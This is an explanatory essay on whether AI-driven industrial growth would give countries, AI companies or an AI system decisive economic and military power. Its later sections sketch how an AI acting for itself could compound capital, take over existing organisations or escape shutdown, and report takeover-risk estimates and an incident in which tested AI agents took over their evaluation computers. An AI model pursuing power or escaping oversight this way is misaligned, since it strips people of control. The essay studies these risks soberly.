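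The share of unavoidable waiting largely determines whether better technology would arrive in time to matter. Suppose the methods for doubling an economy within weeks would take 30 years to develop with ordinary engineering. At Amodei's tenfold speed-up, they would take three years, less than Binder expects an automated economy to need for its first doubling. But they would take at least six years if a fifth of the original 30 were unavoidable waiting, and at least 15 if half were. Within 15 years, an economy using today's methods could already have doubled six times and reached the heat limit.

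## How quickly growth turns into economic and military power

A country gains power over others through growth only if it grows faster than they do. If every economy doubled each year for six years, each would produce 64 times as much but still have the same share of the total.

### Growing faster than a rival

The ratio between two economies changes at the difference between their growth rates. If countries A and B start with outputs A₀ and B₀ and grow at continuous rates a and b, then after t years

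A/B = (A₀/B₀) × e^((a − b)t)

Binder gives the example of a two-year head start when output doubles every year. The leader's output doubles twice while its rival's stays flat, so the leader produces four times as much. Once the rival's output also doubles every year, the ratio stays at four.

The lead would take much longer to build up if both countries started from today's economy, because their automated sectors would be tiny at first. The table applies Binder's start-up formula to two countries of equal size, one starting two years after the other. Each invests 13% of its original GDP a year in an automated sector that grows at 0.6 a year.

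| Years since the leader started | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 30 | 9.7 | 3.1 |

When the follower starts, the leader produces only about 17% more. The follower then has several years to speed up, find allies or interfere before the gap becomes large.

A country can also pull ahead by reinvesting more. On Binder's estimate, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, so one that reinvested everything would double about every 10. If two such countries started equal, the ratio of their outputs would double every 20 months. After five years, the country reinvesting everything would have grown 64-fold and the other eightfold, giving the first about 89% of their combined output.

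Binder notes in *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* that both sides in a military race would probably reinvest heavily. If they did, neither would gain much on the other.

### Whether one country could outgrow the world

A country that led in AI might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The argument is that full automation would make larger economies grow faster, because output would pay for more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output and better technology.

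In the simplest version of hyperbolic growth, output after t years is Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to output, so a country twice as large as its rival has twice the growth rate and keeps pulling further ahead.

Learning across the whole economy has been slower than that. On the economy-wide learning curve, output has to double about three times before costs halve and the growth rate doubles. A country with twice its rival's output would then grow only about 26% faster. The table shows how much difference the speed of learning makes for a country that starts with that lead.

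| Growth of the larger country | Ratio if the growth rate is proportional to output | Ratio if the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of output |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2 | 2 |
| 5-fold | 6 | 3 |
| 60-fold | 61 | 8 |

Waste heat becomes a serious problem when world energy use rises about 60-fold. On the slower curve, the larger country would by then make eight times as much as its rival, a commanding lead but well short of the 99% of world output that Forethought has in mind.

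Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Trading partners supply and learn from one another, so their growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore needs to produce more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

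Forethought thinks the leader in AI might greatly increase its share of world output, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of US output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from one-third to eight-thirds, the United States would produce about 70% of world output. But Britain's rise took generations, and its technology spread abroad in that time. An alliance would start with a larger share, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

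No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend especially heavily on trade. Forethought considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share, and it could demand better terms by threatening to end trade. If its output doubled every year, it would recover the loss in about 19 months. A government bent on dominance might accept that temporary loss, but its citizens might not if their living standards fell by up to two-thirds. Withdrawing from trade gradually would do less economic damage.

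Forethought takes imitation more seriously than any other objection. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, built its R1 model with training techniques developed by US companies. Competition between companies in the leading country would help followers catch up faster. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn more by selling to foreign manufacturers. Their systems might teach workers in Germany to build better robots in German factories, and the German government could tax the output. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought thinks a US-led bloc is most likely to do so, by extending today's export controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries.

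Secrets can also get out without being sold. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in an interview that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, there is a good chance it would leak or be stolen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

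In an online discussion of the Forethought essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one reader disputed how much imitation would matter. The reader argued that if AI made the leader's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, human engineers abroad would still need months to take apart and copy a new product, which would be obsolete by then. The reply was that engineers abroad would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing because it starts with more clues. The reader accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but not for those six months behind.

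The value of a six-month lead depends on how fast economies double. If they double every year, the leader produces about 40% more than the follower, but if they double every month, it produces 64 times as much as the follower. With today's production methods, a follower would have years to copy the leader, so the objection that followers could catch up by imitation is strong. It is much weaker if AI quickly develops the technology for economies to double in weeks.

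The members of a winning alliance would also have to trust one another. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can shut out and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the 51. A shared ideology might hold an alliance together, and if the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

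A leader might not stay ahead, because its growth would slow as it approached physical limits. Forethought expects others to catch up unless the leader has claimed resources in space by then. On Earth, the limit on waste heat could instead protect the leader, because the heat warms every country no matter who releases it. If the leader were already releasing most of the heat the planet can tolerate, its rivals could catch up only by overheating the planet or persuading the leader to cut back.

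### From factories to weapons

Bazilian and Matisek (2025) argue in *Operationalizing the National Defense Industrial Strategy for great power competition* that military strength still depends on industrial capacity, even in an age of digital economies. Binder writes that full automation would remove the need for defence workers and for most soldiers. A state with few people but a large automated industry could then have far more firepower than a populous state without one.

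The country with the best AI would not necessarily have the most industry. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, points out that the US military relies on expensive crewed ships and aircraft, and on missiles that cost millions of dollars and are made only in the hundreds or thousands a year. He thinks economic and military performance increasingly depends on industries with large commercial markets, such as drones and robots, where the United States is far behind China. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could industrialise fastest without being first to human-level AI. One possible reason is that such governments can more easily force their citizens to consume less and reinvest more.

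Factories also have to switch to making weapons. During the Second World War, the United States made arms worth more than $2.4 trillion in today's money, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging America's 21st Century Defense Industrial Base*. It could do this because the government guaranteed contracts and materials to companies that converted their plants. Robots might learn the new work faster than people did, but the factories would still need explosives, tested designs and someone to place orders.

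Making weapons also slows growth, because a machine that makes missiles isn't making more machines. After two years in the start-up example, the leader's automated sector accounts for a share of output roughly five times the share that the United States now spends on its armed forces. But if the sector doubled every year, a country that waited another year could build twice as many weapons. It would therefore be tempted to stay lightly armed while it grew, and its rivals would have a reason to attack early.

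Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its argument. This is a large omission, because rivals would have years to notice the new mines and power stations and respond with sanctions, sabotage or war. The danger is greatest when growth is slow enough for rivals to notice but fast enough to frighten them.

Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between output and power. A country with a tenth of its rival's output could still deter an invasion if it could destroy the rival's largest cities. Missile defences would have to be nearly perfect to change this, since a system that stopped 99% of 1,000 warheads would let ten through. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligent AI will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade and produce defences that no missile can penetrate. Nobody has shown that such defences are possible.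 A country that expected to lose its deterrent might also threaten to use it before that happened. On another Forethought podcast, a guest discussing whether control of space could break nuclear deterrence expected the United States to build that capability but not use it.

A larger economy might also have better weapons. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure probably comes from past growth, when output took about 30 years to double. It would not apply if a country doubled its output by copying existing factories, as in Binder's main estimates, because that would double the number of drones it had without making them more advanced.

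Automation could also change who holds power within a country. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and machines could let every government do the same. Forethought suggests that a small group could also seize power and have obedient AI systems run the state. Binder does not think this is inevitable, since the same machines could build houses and hospitals. But citizens would have more influence over how governments use the machines if they settled the rules while governments still needed their work.

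### What an AI company could gain

The leading AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). At those rates, their combined revenue is about $118 billion a year, roughly 0.1% of world output.

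AI companies have grown extremely fast. Anthropic's revenue in all of 2025 was only $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). If its revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the latest one, it would equal half of today's world output in about four and a half years. But growth had already slowed from the previous quarter, when revenue more than doubled. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation. OpenAI's sales rate did not grow in October and November, and was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

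Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend far more on computing than they now earn. Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion. OpenAI has committed about $750 billion through the end of the decade, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Together, these commitments equal about 0.4% of the world's physical capital, which Forethought puts at roughly $400 trillion.

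These commitments secure computing power but make the companies dependent on their suppliers. OpenAI relies on partners instead of owning its hardware outright, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. The company had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, about 0.06% of the world's average electricity use. Anthropic spent $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, well over half its revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

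Competition also passes much of the benefit to customers. Suppose an AI worker costs $1 an hour to run and a customer would pay up to $10. A monopolist could charge nearly $10, but two companies with equally good systems would undercut each other until the price was close to $1. Customers already switch quickly. Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI's share of business spending, measured against Anthropic, rose from about 20% in January 2026 to nearly 60% after it launched GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. Rivals can also train their models on a leading model's answers, which Anthropic has been trying to limit.

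A company would therefore need to keep a monopoly on the best AI for long enough to build an industry of its own. Forethought gives the example of a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time, more than the $400 trillion held by everyone else. If it doubled every year, passing $400 trillion would take nearly nine years. Forethought considers it plausible but unlikely that a company would overtake everyone else in this way. The company would also need the cooperation of firms such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a rival's offer.

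It would also have to keep the government from intervening for those nine months or nine years. Governments can tax companies, break up monopolies, restrict sales and take over factories. If a company reinvested all its profits, a tax that took a third of them would lengthen its doubling time from 12 months to 18. One commenter on the online essay *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* expects the military and intelligence services to get involved in AI development, and thinks outright nationalisation is plausible.

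Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, told Robert Wiblin that he worries about dangerous imbalances of power if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion, 40 times OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. A high share price would help a company buy factories and lobby politicians, but it would not protect the factories from a government that decided to seize them. Governments might hesitate to do so if they relied on the company's AI or feared that it would move abroad.

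### An AI system acting for itself

An AI system might also try to gain power for its own ends. Suppose it controlled $1 billion of machines and reinvested everything they produced. Its capital would have to double about 17 times to reach $100 trillion, a quarter of the world's physical capital today.

| Doublings | Capital | Time at one doubling a year | Time at one doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
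| 0 | $1 billion | – | – |
| 5 | $32 billion | 5 years | 5 months |
| 10 | $1 trillion | 10 years | 10 months |
| 17 | $131 trillion | 17 years | 17 months |

Reaching $100 trillion would take about 20 years at Binder's doubling time of 1.2 years for existing technology. Doubling every month would require production methods that nobody has developed.

The calculation also assumes that $1 billion of machines can reproduce themselves, which is unrealistic because a single leading-edge chip plant costs at least ten times as much. For years, the AI would have to buy chips, metals and electricity from other companies and sell them something in return. It would also need land, building permits, banks that accepted its money, courts to enforce its contracts, and workers until it had enough robots. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that an AI with goals in the physical world would have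 to get robots or willing people to act for it.

Each of these dependencies gives people a chance to stop the AI. By the tenth doubling, it would control $1 trillion of capital, nearly a fifth as much as all US manufacturing uses. A government could tax the AI's industry, seize it or cut off its electricity.

But people would not necessarily want to restrain the business. Suppliers might be glad to have a customer who paid on time, and the courts that could restrain the business would also protect its property. Any town with one of its factories would risk losing jobs and tax revenue.

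An AI might not need to build its own industry. If it gained control of an organisation that already had $1 trillion of capital, it would skip the first ten doublings. People who seize power in a coup get the existing army to obey them, or at least not to resist. Similarly, if managers, officials or officers trusted an AI to make their decisions, it could gain influence over existing factories and weapons.

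An advanced AI would still need people to dig ore and repair power lines, but rulers have always depended on farmers without having to obey them. Workers could stop an AI by refusing to work, but only if enough of them knew what was happening, agreed that it was dangerous and acted together. An AI's material dependence on people is therefore good evidence that it could not soon do without them, but weaker evidence that it could not control them.

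### How much time people would have to respond

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (November 2026), Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks the chance would be about 50% if companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the actual chance is much lower because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, but he still considers the risk exceptionally high.

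Christiano says that no quantitative model supports these figures and that any number is a personal judgement. His own estimate has risen quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that by November Christiano thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.

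His main evidence is how fast AI has improved. On a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each, AI systems completed about 40% acceptably, up from less than 2% a year earlier. He also thinks that, because of AI, mathematics advanced more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. These results support his view that much more capable systems could arrive soon, but they don't show that those systems would try to take control, or that they would succeed.

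He thinks a closer precedent is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. He thinks a real takeover attempt would go almost the same way, except that the AI would also treat people as obstacles and aim for full control. Mowshowitz agrees that a similar incident with a more capable model could escalate, but suspects that many people do not believe this.

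The case for a longer timescale is strongest if an AI would need its own industry. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought write that many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so slower industrial growth would delay takeover by those routes. In Binder's model, the US electricity supply takes four to five years to double even after full automation. People still do most physical work today. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, expects superintelligent AI to shorten the timescale to months by converting car factories to make robots. But converting a single plant can take most of a year, and precision gears would still be scarce.

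These delays would do little to prevent a takeover that relied on existing institutions. Christiano's list of advantages AI could have includes drones, robots and new weapons, but also hacking, politics and persuasion, which need far less new industry. The time available to prevent such a takeover would depend mainly on how capable AI became and how much authority people gave it.

People would also have to use whatever time they had. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano warns that it could be hard to get enough people to agree to shut down a dangerous system. Any country or company that stopped using AI would fear losing ground to those that continued, and the AI itself might disrupt attempts to coordinate. Shutting down a system would be much easier while AI sales are only about a thousandth of world output than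 after hospitals, banks and armies have come to rely on AI, which could happen in the years an AI would need to build its own industry.
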